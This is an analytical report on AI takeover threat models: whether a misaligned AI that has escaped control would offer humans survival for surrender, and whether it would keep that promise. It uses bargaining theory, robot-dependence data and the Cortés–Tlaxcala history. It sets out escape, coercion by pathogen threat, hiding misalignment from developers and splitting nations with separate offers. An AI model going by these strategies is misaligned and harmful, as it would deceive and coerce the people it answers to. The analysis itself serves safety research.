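# Promises of survival in exchange for surrender to an AI, and whether they would be kept

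## The surrender offer and the three questions it raises

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One of its central worries is that a future AI might take control of the world from people. An AI that tried this might not have to defeat everyone, because it could offer to let people live if they stopped resisting, as many human conquerors have done. People would then have to decide whether to trust the offer.

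Suppose an AI has escaped the control of the company that built it. It has designed a pathogen that could kill most of humanity, and it has shown governments enough evidence to convince them. But it runs on chips in data centres that people maintain, and it depends on people to run the power plants and chip factories. If it used the pathogen, it would soon lose the machines it runs on. So it promises governments that their people will live if they leave the data centres alone and let the building of robots continue. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, sketched an offer of this kind in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, and added that the promise of good treatment "may or may not be true".

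### Basic terms

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers, and people in general, want. Takeover means that such an AI gains effective control of the world against human wishes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, excludes power that an AI gets by paying or trading with humans, if it largely upholds the deals. Surrender is an awkward case for this exclusion because an AI could gain power through surrender terms and then keep them. It still counts as takeover, whether or not the AI keeps the terms, because people who accept an outcome only to avoid death have not wished for it.

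A surrender offer is a promise to leave alive those who stop resisting. Its terms are what each side must do, for whom and for how long. A bare promise that those who do not interfere will live leaves open whether it covers their children or the citizens of a government that refused, whether it lapses after ten years, and what sort of life the survivors would have. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a very slight wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing the survivors in a shelter. That would satisfy the literal terms of a promise of survival.

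Robotic self-sufficiency is the point at which machines can run, repair and expand the AI's whole industrial base without human labour. The definition follows an idea from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra's test, proposed in January 2026, is whether the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. With anything like today's hardware, passing would require swarms of robots to maintain the power grid and the buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. An AI clever enough to run a power plant through robots would still fail the test if people ran the power plants and nobody had built the robots.

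Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize the world and hold it firmly before they are self-sufficient, while they still rely on people for key physical tasks. While they depend on people, they could not kill everyone without destroying themselves too. Surrender offers like the one in the scenario would come during this period of dependence.

### How far AI still depends on people

In late 2026, AI still depends almost entirely on people. Cotra guesses, in a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, that sustaining the AI systems now running takes tens of millions of people (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). The factories and machines for fully automated production do not yet exist (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). Factories have about 5 million industrial robots, but the world average is 152 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees,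 or roughly one robot to 66 people (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Humanoid robots, which could in principle do jobs designed around human bodies, remain few. Makers shipped a little over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count reported by the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网 (2026, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*). More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data production and research (Counterpoint Research, *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*). When the company Figure tested its humanoids on chores such as folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes, they completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). For now, the AI industry's demand for human labour is growing. Data centre projects are raising wages in the skilled trades and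 worsening a shortage of construction workers (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*). *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the skilled labour required at about five person-years per megawatt of new data centre and six per megawatt of new generating capacity. A one-gigawatt site with its own power supply would therefore take around 11,000 person-years of skilled labour.

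In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree sharply about how long this will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median guess of fifty. They disagree partly about whether today's humanoid robots are of little use because of poor hardware or poor AI. Lee stresses hands, batteries and repair bills, where progress has historically been slow. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI, which is improving fast, and Binder agrees that hardware is not what holds robots back. They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra expects AI systems either to have trained on that know-how by then, because automating it is profitable,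 or to work it out by trial and error.

Even on the shorter forecasts, there is probably a gap between when AI can outthink people and when it can do without them. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons. First, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Second, robots that build robots take longer to multiply than software that improves software. Binder models the build-out from American industrial data and finds that, if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, robot production would need a few years to climb from near zero to tens of millions of units. That is long enough to give an AI a strong reason to seek people's cooperation.

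### Three questions

Arguments about whether to trust such an offer often run together three separate questions.

- Would a misaligned AI make the offer? That depends on what it stands to gain from people's compliance now.
- Would the offer be credible? A credible promise is one that its hearer has good reason to expect the promiser to keep, given the promiser's later incentives and motives.
- Would the AI keep it? That depends on the AI's position after people have complied, perhaps years later, when little about the original situation may remain.

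The answers to these questions can differ. An AI that does not intend to spare anyone may still make the offer, because it loses almost nothing by doing so, and governments may well believe it. People can believe a promise that is not credible, especially when they expect to die within days otherwise. It is just as possible that governments will refuse an AI that really would spare everyone, and that people will die resisting it, because a lying AI would send exactly the same message and governments cannot tell which of the two they face.

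An AI's sincerity when it makes the offer also doesn't determine what happens afterwards. A successor with different goals might replace a sincere AI, and an insincere one might decide, once in control, that killing everybody isn't worth the effort.

For this reason, evidence about one question is often only weak evidence about another. For example, Redwood Research doubts that takeover would end in literal extinction, largely because AIs may care a little about human lives, or someone else may give them a reason to act as if they did. If this is right, people who surrender are more likely to survive, but the same is equally true of people to whom the AI promised nothing, so it does not show that the promise makes anyone safer.

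### What a surrender offer is not

A surrender offer nearly always combines a promise to people who give in with a threat against people who resist, and it is easy to judge both by the threat alone. Governments that were certain the AI could kill their populations would still have no reason to comply if they expected it to kill those who complied too.

In a truce, both sides keep their armies and can resume fighting if the other cheats, which is much of why truces hold. A side that surrenders gives up that ability. The scenario above is dangerously ambiguous between the two. At first governments keep their armies and only refrain from bombing data centres, which looks like a truce. As the robots multiply month by month, the arrangement turns into surrender without anyone signing anything new.

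In a trade between equals, each party gives the other something it wants, and can withhold the next delivery if the last one it received was short. Shulman described to Patel how an AI might offer technology to countries behind in the AI race in return for server farms and workers, including some goods whose benefits the country could verify at once. Survival is different because the AI provides it one day at a time, and however many days it has already provided, the people who surrendered can never collect the rest in advance.

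A takeover may involve no offer at all. In another scenario Shulman described to Patel, people believe their AI systems are loyal and keep using them to build automated factories and armies, until the army disobeys an order. An AI in that position already has all the cooperation it needs and would risk losing it by announcing itself. A surrender offer therefore comes from an AI whose disloyalty people have discovered, or one that has some reason not to wait.

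### The keeping condition

Several quite different things could lead an AI to keep its promise, and a simple inequality helps to hold them apart. The AI keeps the promise if

U + R + F + E + V ≥ K

where

- U is the continuing usefulness of living humans to the AI;
- R is the value to it of a reputation for keeping terms;
- F is the cost of breaking the promise by force, including damage to its own equipment and the chance that the attack fails;
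- E is any penalty that others can impose on it for breaking the promise;
- V is the weight that the AI itself gives to keeping its word or to human life;
- K is the cost of leaving humans alive, which covers land, energy, delay and whatever danger the survivors still pose.

This report uses the inequality to keep track of the considerations, and nobody has tested it as a theory. It measures six different things in one unit, whatever the AI is trying to get, and adds them up as if they were independent, which they aren't. For example, workers whom the AI needs can also go on strike, so a high U tends to come with a higher E. The inequality also assumes that the AI acts sensibly on its own motives. Redwood Research thinks it unlikely, though possible, that an AI would have a very slight wish to keep people alive and never get round to acting on it. Finally, an AI that keeps its promise this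 year must decide again next year, when all the quantities may have changed.

Robotic self-sufficiency affects U most directly, lowering it in stages. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes stages in the automation of AI production, meaning the whole supply chain, including chips, chip factories and power plants. Today, removing the humans from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100%. An AI that killed everyone now would lose everything it hoped to produce, so U outweighs any plausible K. At the stage Cotra calls adequacy, machines can just barely keep production going without humans. U is still very large but finite, and a patient AI might accept the loss. Parity comes when losing the AIs would slow production more than losing the humans would. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans were gone, because dealing with them and feeding them uses more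 resources than their work is worth. U is then zero or negative as far as production goes.

Even now U protects only the people whose work the AI needs. Tens of millions of workers is roughly 1% of the world's population or less, although they rely on many others to feed and care for them. As the AI needs fewer workers, it has less need to bargain with whole nations. Cotra, in Cotra and Lee, observes that once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

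F and E may shrink along with U. An automated industrial base can make weapons as easily as other goods, which makes force easier to use, and people whose labour nobody needs cannot punish a breach by refusing to work. Binder compares this to rulers who get their revenue from oil instead of taxes, who can ignore their people and often do.

After self-sufficiency, then, the promise holds if R, V and what remains of F and E add up to more than K. Losing U does not by itself break the promise. In an invented example, U is 1,000 before self-sufficiency, the other four reasons total 10, and K is 1. Self-sufficiency removes the 1,000 and 8 of the 10. The remaining 2 is still more than K, so the promise holds. If K had been 3, the promise would have failed, but nobody could have told the two cases apart from the AI's behaviour while U was 1,000.

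## Why an AI might offer survival, and to whom

An AI gains from offering people survival only if their compliance is worth more to it than fighting them or keeping quiet. In Shulman's scenario, people could still destroy the AI's servers, so it threatens mass death and promises good treatment to keep governments from interfering while it builds robots.

Patel asked Shulman whether governments would decide that letting most of their people die was better than losing all power to the AI. Shulman replied that refusing would mean certain death now, while accepting would leave some hope of catching up and some hope that the AI would keep its promise. Shulman thought the threat alone would not be enough for a takeover, but it would deter many countermeasures, because governments treat a power that can destroy their country very differently from a criminal.

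Shulman also described a harsher version, in which the AI carries out its attack but protects everyone who submits. Undecided governments would see people who surrendered living while others died. Shulman thought this could plausibly lead a large number of people to surrender themselves or their states. The survivors would be better evidence than a promise alone, but only of how the AI treats people who submit while it still wants others to surrender.

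### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out a model that both optimists and pessimists about conflict with AI now use. Fearon started from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. War harms both sides, so they should be able to divide whatever they are fighting over in a way that leaves both better off than fighting would.

Put an AI on one side and humanity on the other. The prize, say control of the world's resources, is worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. Fighting costs the AI c_A and costs people c_H, both measured in the same units as the prize. So the expected value of fighting is

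- for the AI: p − c_A
- for people: (1 − p) − c_H

Now suppose they settle, and the AI gets a share x while people keep 1 − x. The AI prefers this to fighting if x is more than p − c_A. People prefer it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_H, or equivalently if x is less than p + c_H. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives the AI between p − c_A and p + c_H, which is called the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_H, the amount a fight would waste, so a range exists whenever a fight would waste anything.

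If p = 0.9, c_A = 0.05 and c_H = 0.08, fighting is worth 0.85 to the AI and 0.02 to people, and the fight destroys the remaining 0.13. Both sides do better with any deal that gives the AI between 0.85 and 0.98, which leaves people between 0.15 and 0.02. The model doesn't determine where in that range the deal will fall. Shulman expects the AI to bargain better than the best human negotiators and to know a lot of secret information about the people it bargains with, which would push the deal towards 0.98.

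Fearon's result needs three assumptions. One is that p has a true value and both sides know it does, though they may disagree about what it is. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 99% and people put it at 50%, then with the same costs the AI will demand at least 0.94 and people will concede at most 0.58. The range still exists, but the two sides can't agree on a deal within it. An AI could narrow the gap by demonstrating what it can do, but the demonstration might do great harm or help people prepare a defence.

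The model also assumes that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they please. Although each person is either alive or dead, an AI and a government can still bargain over how many people live, on how much land and for how long. Fearon similarly argues that in wars over which prince should take a throne, the sides could usually compromise through side-payments or links to other issues.

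An AI would give up little by promising survival in such a deal. The model counts deaths as part of the cost of fighting, so people who settle and live avoid that part of the cost even if they get nothing else. In the example, if c_H were 0.10 instead of 0.08, the top of the range would reach 1. People would then do no worse by handing over everything in return for their lives than by fighting. Keeping them alive may take only a small part of what the AI would control, and Shulman imagines it arguing that sparing humanity "wouldn't be that costly".

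The timing makes the promise even easier for the AI to make. Governments keep their side of the bargain immediately, by leaving the data centres alone, while the AI has many years to keep its side and may never do so if it intends to cheat.

### Would a misaligned AI rather settle?

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks a misaligned AI would more likely reach a settlement with people than go to war with them. Barnett argued for this in April 2024, drawing on Fearon's model, in an online discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Barnett says the model already allows for an AI with different goals from ours and much more power, which are the usual reasons for expecting war. Economists routinely treat strangers, companies and countries as having no goals in common, yet they don't predict war as the normal result, because war is wasteful and risky.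 Barnett adds that if people are easy to defeat, they are also little threat, so an AI gains less by defeating them. Barnett doesn't think a settlement is guaranteed, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if transformative AI arrives this century.

One of Barnett's critics accepts that negotiation is likely and asks how much people would get out of it. People can get no more from an AI than it would lose by eliminating them, because otherwise it would do better to fight. If p is the AI's chance of winning and c_A is what it would lose by fighting, the bottom of the bargaining range is the smallest share the AI would accept, p − c_A. That leaves people with at most 1 − p + c_A, or c_A if the AI is certain to win.

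The critic doubts that c_A would be large enough to support everyone now alive. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, humanity would take up 4 to 5% of the world's land. The AI might lose much less than that by killing people. People could try to raise c_A by threatening to destroy resources, but the critic doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons would be enough against an AI that had spread too widely to switch off. On this view, both sides could prefer a settlement to war even if that settlement left most people dead.

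Much of this disagreement depends on what the prize is, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the winner gains. If the AI wants resources far beyond Earth, even a war that set it back by fifty years might lose it only a tiny fraction of the prize, and c_A would be close to zero. But a tiny fraction of that prize could be more than humanity needs. *Agenda*, an essay on how people might trade with misaligned AIs, imagines an AI with a 99.9% chance of taking over that offers people the remaining 0.1% of the reachable universe. That would be ample for everyone, if they got it. In the first few decades, though, most of the universe is out of reach, and the AI needs food, land and energy on Earth to expand, so the critic's objection is strong for that period. Barnett's optimism is more plausible over the long run, but then people must wait for their share while the AI's power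 grows, which raises the separate problem of whether it would ever hand the share over.

Barnett also has in mind AIs that compete with one another under a system of law, hold property and get rich by working. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, conclude that if AIs have no legal rights, humans and AIs each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, although the fight would be costly. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that many small trades become worth more than a fight. An AI that makes a surrender offer is already outside any such system. Barnett's argument gives it a reason to prefer a deal, but nothing in that situation makes either side keep one.

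### When no offer would come

An AI that can stay hidden will often do better to say nothing. According to *Agenda*, a misaligned AI is in this position today. In the essay's example, an AI has a 20% chance of taking over. Ideally, it would tell its developers this, promise not to try, and ask them in return not to delete it and to split the future 80/20. If the developers then revealed defences that cut its chance to 5%, the split could change to match. But an AI that confessed now would have no assurance that its developers wouldn't use the confession against it, so it is better off hiding and attempting a takeover.

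Shulman gives another reason for an AI to hide, besides keeping the help of people who trust it. There are a limited number of giant server farms, and people know where they are, so an AI that has taken over their software has nowhere better to go.

Suppose the AI could get 90% of the prize by bargaining today. If discovery would leave it with nothing, it should wait only if it has a better than 90% chance of staying hidden until it can take everything. If it could still make its offer after being discovered, waiting would be worthwhile at much lower odds. Competition might make it move early. Shulman points out that a later generation of AIs could replace it, or other AIs might want to attempt a takeover sooner.

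At the other extreme, an AI may be so strong that it has little reason to offer a deal. As p approaches 1 and c_A approaches 0, the bottom of the bargaining range approaches 1. The AI then has almost nothing to gain from an agreement, even though people might accept almost any terms. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* leaves such AIs out of its analysis because bargaining models don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills.

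An AI might have no need for people to surrender even before it had a large robot army. Shulman describes a compact, hidden industrial base that could slowly rebuild everything else. An AI with such a base could accept the loss of nearly all the world's workers and factories, so human threats to destroy them would no longer deter it. It might still decide to leave people alive.

### Offers made to one country at a time

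An offer to humanity as a whole has no obvious recipient. *Agenda* points out that humanity is not a single agent and that nobody has the authority to guarantee that everyone complies. This is a serious problem for people who want to make a deal with an AI, but it may help an AI that wants people to surrender, because it can approach them separately.

The AI's technology would appeal most to countries that were behind in AI or on bad terms with the leading powers. Shulman suggested the AI could also promise to spare them from attack, and tell each country that another would accept if it refused. The AI could also approach a country's leader directly. A leader who believes that refusing means being killed today faces a different choice from the country as a whole. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman agreed that one might hope so,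 but thought the AI would have plenty of arguments to use.

An invented example shows why countries might surrender separately even though they would all do better by holding out together. Countries A and B are equally strong. If both hold out, they can shut the AI down, though with heavy losses, and each gets a payoff of 6. If only one surrenders, the AI uses that country's factories to win. The country that surrendered escapes the fighting and is rewarded with technology, for a payoff of 7, while the AI destroys the other, which gets 0. If both surrender, the AI has no need to reward either, and they live at its mercy with a payoff of 3 each.

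| | B holds out | B surrenders |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A surrenders** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A doesn't know what B will do, but does better by surrendering either way. If B holds out, A gets 7 by surrendering and 6 by holding out. If B surrenders, A gets 3 by surrendering and 0 by holding out. The same is true for B, so both surrender and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding out.

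These payoffs assume that both countries trust the AI completely. If they instead give it an even chance of keeping its word, and a broken promise counts as 0, the 7 falls to 3.5 and the 3 to 1.5. Each country should now hold out if it thinks the other has at least a 37.5% chance of doing the same. Doubt about the AI's promise therefore makes it possible for both to hold out, but they still have to trust each other.

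They could also agree beforehand to punish any country that surrenders, for instance by attacking the data centres on its territory. If the punishment reduced the 7 to below 6, surrendering first would no longer be the better choice. Shulman expects the AI to counter this by quickly making its allies too dangerous to attack. An AI that can greatly improve a country's weapons and intelligence also needs fewer allies.

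A common front is harder to maintain with more countries. If each of 190 countries independently had a 99% chance of refusing an AI's offer, the chance that all refused would be only about 15%. Not every country has enough industry to be useful to an AI, so a single defection might not be fatal, but one by a major industrial power could be.

### Tlaxcala and Cortés

Shulman's historical comparison is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with a small force, and by 1521 he had overthrown the Aztec empire with an army in which local allies greatly outnumbered Spaniards. Shulman told Patel that the Spaniards then gradually subjugated all of these allies too. That simplifies what happened to the best-known ally, Tlaxcala, a confederation of four small states near the heart of the empire.

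Tlaxcala had been fighting the Mexica, now usually called Aztecs, long before the Spaniards arrived. Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, describes a war only two years before Cortés came, in which a blockade cut off imports such as salt and starved a great many Tlaxcalans. Even so, the ruling council split over Cortés's proposal of an alliance. One faction wanted to accept, while another wanted to attack the Spaniards, fearing they might be friends of the Mexica or become a new rival. The council decided to offer friendship but attack anyway. If the attack failed, it would blame other groups and join the alliance.

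The attack failed to drive the Spaniards away. Cortés wrote to the king that the Tlaxcalan leaders then asked for pardon and to enter the royal service (his letter is reproduced in the American Historical Association's *Cortés Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief*). He wrote that they also said they had never had a master and had always defended themselves against Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler.

This is good evidence that separate offers can work, even on people deeply suspicious of the party making them. It is weaker evidence for the dilemma in the table, because Tlaxcala and the Mexica were already enemies before Cortés arrived. Holding out alongside the Mexica would have kept the Spaniards away but left Tlaxcala next to the enemy that had just starved it. That outcome was probably worth much less than 6 to Tlaxcala, and joining Cortés may simply have been the better choice.

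The Tlaxcalans could choose sides again in July 1520, after the Mexica had driven Cortés's army out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. *El regreso del ejército aliado* (Cossich Vielman and Jaramillo Arango, 2020) describes the Tlaxcalans and their allies leaving the city with heavy losses, many wounded and all without food. When the Spaniards crossed into Tlaxcala on 8 July, the inhabitants received them well, according to Cortés's account in *Xicotencatl and Other Tlaxcalan Leaders Promise to Help Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004). Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed the weakened army, but instead joined it in campaigns against towns subject to the Mexica.

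Juárez (2020), in *La que pudo haber sido traición*, argues that the Tlaxcalans were loyal to their own idea of what an alliance required, not to the foreigners. Cortés reported to the king that they had "acknowledged themselves as subjects and vassals". From the start, Tlaxcala seems to have believed it had made an alliance, while Cortés treated it as a submission.

Guzmán Ortiz (2021) recounts in *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala* that shortly before the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés promised Tlaxcala freedom from tribute, the payments that the Spanish Crown took from conquered peoples. The colonial authorities levied it anyway, so heavily that it became a main cause of the province's economic decline in the later sixteenth century. Tlaxcala's council wrote to the king in 1561 and 1562, sent formal proofs of its services, and received royal decrees in 1569, 1575, 1585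 and 1590, but it was still petitioning in 1624 and in the 1680s. The petitioners had a motive to exaggerate Cortés's promise, and its exact terms are hard to recover.

Some Tlaxcalans did better than the province as a whole. According to *Calidad, Genealogy, and Disputed Free-colored Tributary Status in New Spain*, their descendants could claim exemption from tribute throughout the colonial period, along with land rights and a separate legal status. The right to claim an exemption had some value, but Cortés had promised more than an exemption they would have to keep claiming for generations.

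The promise of self-government was kept for much longer. In 1535 the king formally pledged that Tlaxcala would keep its autonomy, and Ocon finds that it did until Spanish rule in Mexico collapsed nearly three centuries later. Huejotzingo had also joined Cortés against the Mexica, but by 1560 its council was begging for relief from massive tribute in its *Letter to the King of Spain*.

Spain kept its promise of self-government to Tlaxcala much better than its promise of freedom from tribute, probably in part because self-government took little away from the Crown, while the tribute exemption would have cost it revenue every year. In the keeping condition, K was low for self-government and high for the exemption.

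Ocon gives most of the credit to the Tlaxcalans. Their leaders adopted Catholicism and a Spanish style of government, presented the province as a loyal vassal, and negotiated over each new demand. They also appealed to different colonial authorities as it suited them. This worked because the king could overrule the officials who governed Mexico. A country that surrendered to an AI with effective control of the world would have no higher authority to appeal to.

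The Spaniards also had a reason to keep the Tlaxcalans alive that did not depend on any promise, since the Crown could collect tribute only from living people. As Patel remarked to Shulman, much of the value of a conquered region lies in its people, so a coloniser who wants that value has to keep them alive.

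## Promises made by a side whose power is growing

People who settle with an AI while it still depends on them must wait for most of what it promises, and its power grows while they wait. By the time the promise falls due, they may have lost the leverage that led the AI to make it. Political scientists have long studied the same problem between rising and declining states.

### The commitment problem

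Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it, and nobody else can make it comply. Fearon's illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep each other honest by punishing cheating the next time they meet. That doesn't work for the gunslingers, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is cheated dies and can't punish the other.

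In Fearon's commitment problems, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. So even if an AI described its goals with complete honesty, and people could confirm them by examining its workings, they still couldn't rely on its promise if those goals gave it a reason to break the deal later.

The most relevant form here is preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. Fearon thinks the declining power fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a future attack, as is usually assumed. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia could have pressed Austria without a war, because Austria would have had to give way. Fearon thinks such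 a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

### A two-period case

Fearon's model of preventive war has infinitely many periods, but two, now and later, are enough to show how it works. Control of the world's resources, worth 1 in the static bargaining range, is here worth 1 in each period, and both sides multiply later value by δ, a number below 1. The AI's chance of winning a war is p1 now and will be p2 later. War reduces the AI's payoff by c_A and people's by c_H, and the winner of a war fought now controls the resources in both periods.

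If people fight now, they can expect

(1 − p1)(1 + δ) − c_H.

If they settle, the most the AI can give them now is everything, which is worth 1. Later, the AI could get p2 − c_A by fighting, so it will not accept less than that, and people can hold at most 1 − p2 + c_A. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the point generally: a side whose power is growing can credibly promise only what is left after it has taken what it could win by force. A settlement is therefore worth at most

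1 + δ(1 − p2 + c_A)

to people. Fighting now is better for them only if the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

δ(p2 − p1) > p1 + c_H + δc_A.

The left side is what people will lose from the shift in power. The right side is what they give up by fighting now: they risk losing what they have in the present period, they suffer the damage of the war, and they lose the small later share that the AI would have let them keep to avoid its own losses from fighting.

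If p2 = 0.95, δ = 0.9, c_H = 0.1 and c_A = 0.05, whether people should fight depends on how strong the AI already is.

| | AI's chance now is 0.2 | AI's chance now is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of the condition | 0.675 | 0.315 |
| Right side of the condition | 0.345 | 0.745 |
| Value to people of fighting now | 1.42 | 0.66 |
| Most that people can get by settling | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Better choice for people | Fight | Settle |

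When the AI's chance of winning is 0.2, both sides lose something by fighting. The AI can expect only 0.33 from a war now, so it would rather give people everything now and 47% of the prize later. People would also prefer that to war. But once the AI's chance of winning has reached 95%, it will do better by fighting than by handing over more than 10%, so it would break a promise of 47%. People who foresee this will attack at once, even though both sides would be better off with the deal.

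When the AI already has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, people should settle even though they expect it to break any generous promise about the future. Getting everything now and nothing later would be worth 1 to them, while fighting is worth only 0.66. The AI wouldn't offer them everything, because it could expect 1.09 from a war, but both sides would accept a deal that gave people between 57% and 72% now and 10% later.

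An AI can also get a settlement without improving its odds of winning, by making war worse for people. If c_H rises above 0.43 in the first case, people should settle in that case too. The pathogen in Shulman's scenario has this effect, even if using it would also destroy the AI.

### When the loss is permanent

The advice to settle at 0.6 depends heavily on there being only two periods. In Fearon's version, the periods go on for ever, and in each one the stronger side demands so much that the weaker side is only just willing to accept. People should then fight if

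δp2 − p1 > c_H(1 − δ)².

With the same numbers, the left side is 0.255 and the right side is 0.001, so people should fight. Fighting is worth 3.9 to them, and settling at most 1.36. The present makes up more than half of the total value in the two-period case but only a tenth in the endless one, so a good settlement in the present counts for much less there. People who care about later generations should be more willing to fight at bad odds, if they are sure the odds will get worse.

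Extinction fits poorly into either version. The models measure outcomes in shares of a prize, and a share of zero could mean that people are alive with nothing or dead. Everyone might be able to live on a tiny share, and a war that people "win" might kill most of them. If survival were all that mattered and a victorious AI would kill everyone, then people facing an AI with a 0.6 chance of winning should settle only if they thought it at least 40% likely to spare them afterwards, even if settling first gave them most of the world's resources for one period.

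The models also assume that both sides know p2. In reality people would be guessing, and settling might give them time to catch up, as Shulman suggested. That is much less likely if the settlement forbids them to do things that might help, such as building their own AI systems.

### Robots and the cost of force

In the two-period case, the largest share people can hold in the second period is 1 − p2 + c_A, the chance that an attack on them fails plus the damage the attack does to the AI. This is F in the keeping condition, the amount the AI loses by breaking its promise by force. With the numbers above, F is 0.10. If the AI lost only 0.02 by keeping people alive, it would have enough reason to let them live even if it had no use for them and did not care about keeping its word, though it might take nearly everything else. People who wanted only to survive could accept this kind of peace,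 even though the declining side in Fearon's model has reason to fear it.

Robotic self-sufficiency can change that. Robots that can take over the power stations, repair war damage and build more factories elsewhere would reduce both the harm people could do and their chance of winning, even if the AI became no cleverer. If p2 rose to 0.999 and c_A fell to 0.001, F would be 0.002. Sparing people at a loss of 0.02 would then leave the AI worse off, unless it had some other reason to spare them.

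Guarding survivors can also take a lot of resources. Powell notes that most models of war count the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed. A state that has to pay for its defences year after year may prefer one war that removes the threat for good. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to the secretary of state that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If an AI had to spend 0.001 of the prize in every period on watching the survivors, the total at δ = 0.9 would be 0.01 over an endless future, so a war that used up 0.005 would take less of the prize. But Eisenhower did not start that war, and an AI with robots everywhere might need very few resources to watch people.

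The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the case where the AI starts at 0.2, peace saves 0.15, while the amount the AI can secure by force rises by 0.48. A slower shift might never exceed the saving from peace. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side a little stronger, and so leads to another demand. As long as power shifts smoothly, the two sides never fight, and the growing side keeps demanding as much as the other will accept. In Powell's own variant, where war destroys a fraction d of the prize, only a sudden jump of at least d/(1 − d) in the chance of winning makes war certain. If war would destroy 10%, that is a jump of about 11 percentage points.

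An agreement to let an AI keep building robots could easily work like this, since no single month's robots would be worth fighting a war over. The alternative is to refuse the first small demand. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected the Soviet Union to use them to press for more. This led to the Winter War, which Fearon thinks both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

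In principle, the growing side can solve the problem by limiting its own growth, and Fearon notes that it may want to, because that can save it from an attack. An AI would have to keep the robots from becoming self-sufficient, in a way that people could check. But an AI usually makes the offer to get the robots built.

### Goldstein on AI and humanity

Goldstein applies this theory to AI and argues that war between AIs and humanity is a serious possibility, even if both act rationally. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves, so that each advance speeds up the next. Goldstein also draws on the political scientist Jack Levy's work to argue that a fast shift leaves the declining side little time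 to arm, find allies or come to terms. All three reasons mostly concern software, so the part of the shift that depends on robots would probably be slower.

Some bargains would themselves shift power, such as one that weakens an AI by letting people keep an off-switch, or one that strengthens it by letting it improve itself. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement or a few robot factories therefore allows a little of the shift that people were afraid of.

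Goldstein also expects that a war with an AI would be hard to keep limited. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it is confident that the other will. An AI may have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return. The AI would then lack, from the start, one of the usual reasons to keep a promise not to harm civilians after a surrender.

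To lower the risk, Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and, in particular, limiting how much AI systems can improve other AI systems. People would need to impose these limits while they still control the developers. Once an AI has escaped and is making offers, it would have to agree to a cap as part of the deal.

Goldstein's bargaining model leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than people. When an AI offers survival in exchange for surrender, it still needs people's data centres and power plants, and the model fits reasonably well. By the time the AI has to keep its promise, it may be so strong that the model no longer applies. The model can then explain why people accepted the offer, but it gives them no reason to expect to survive.

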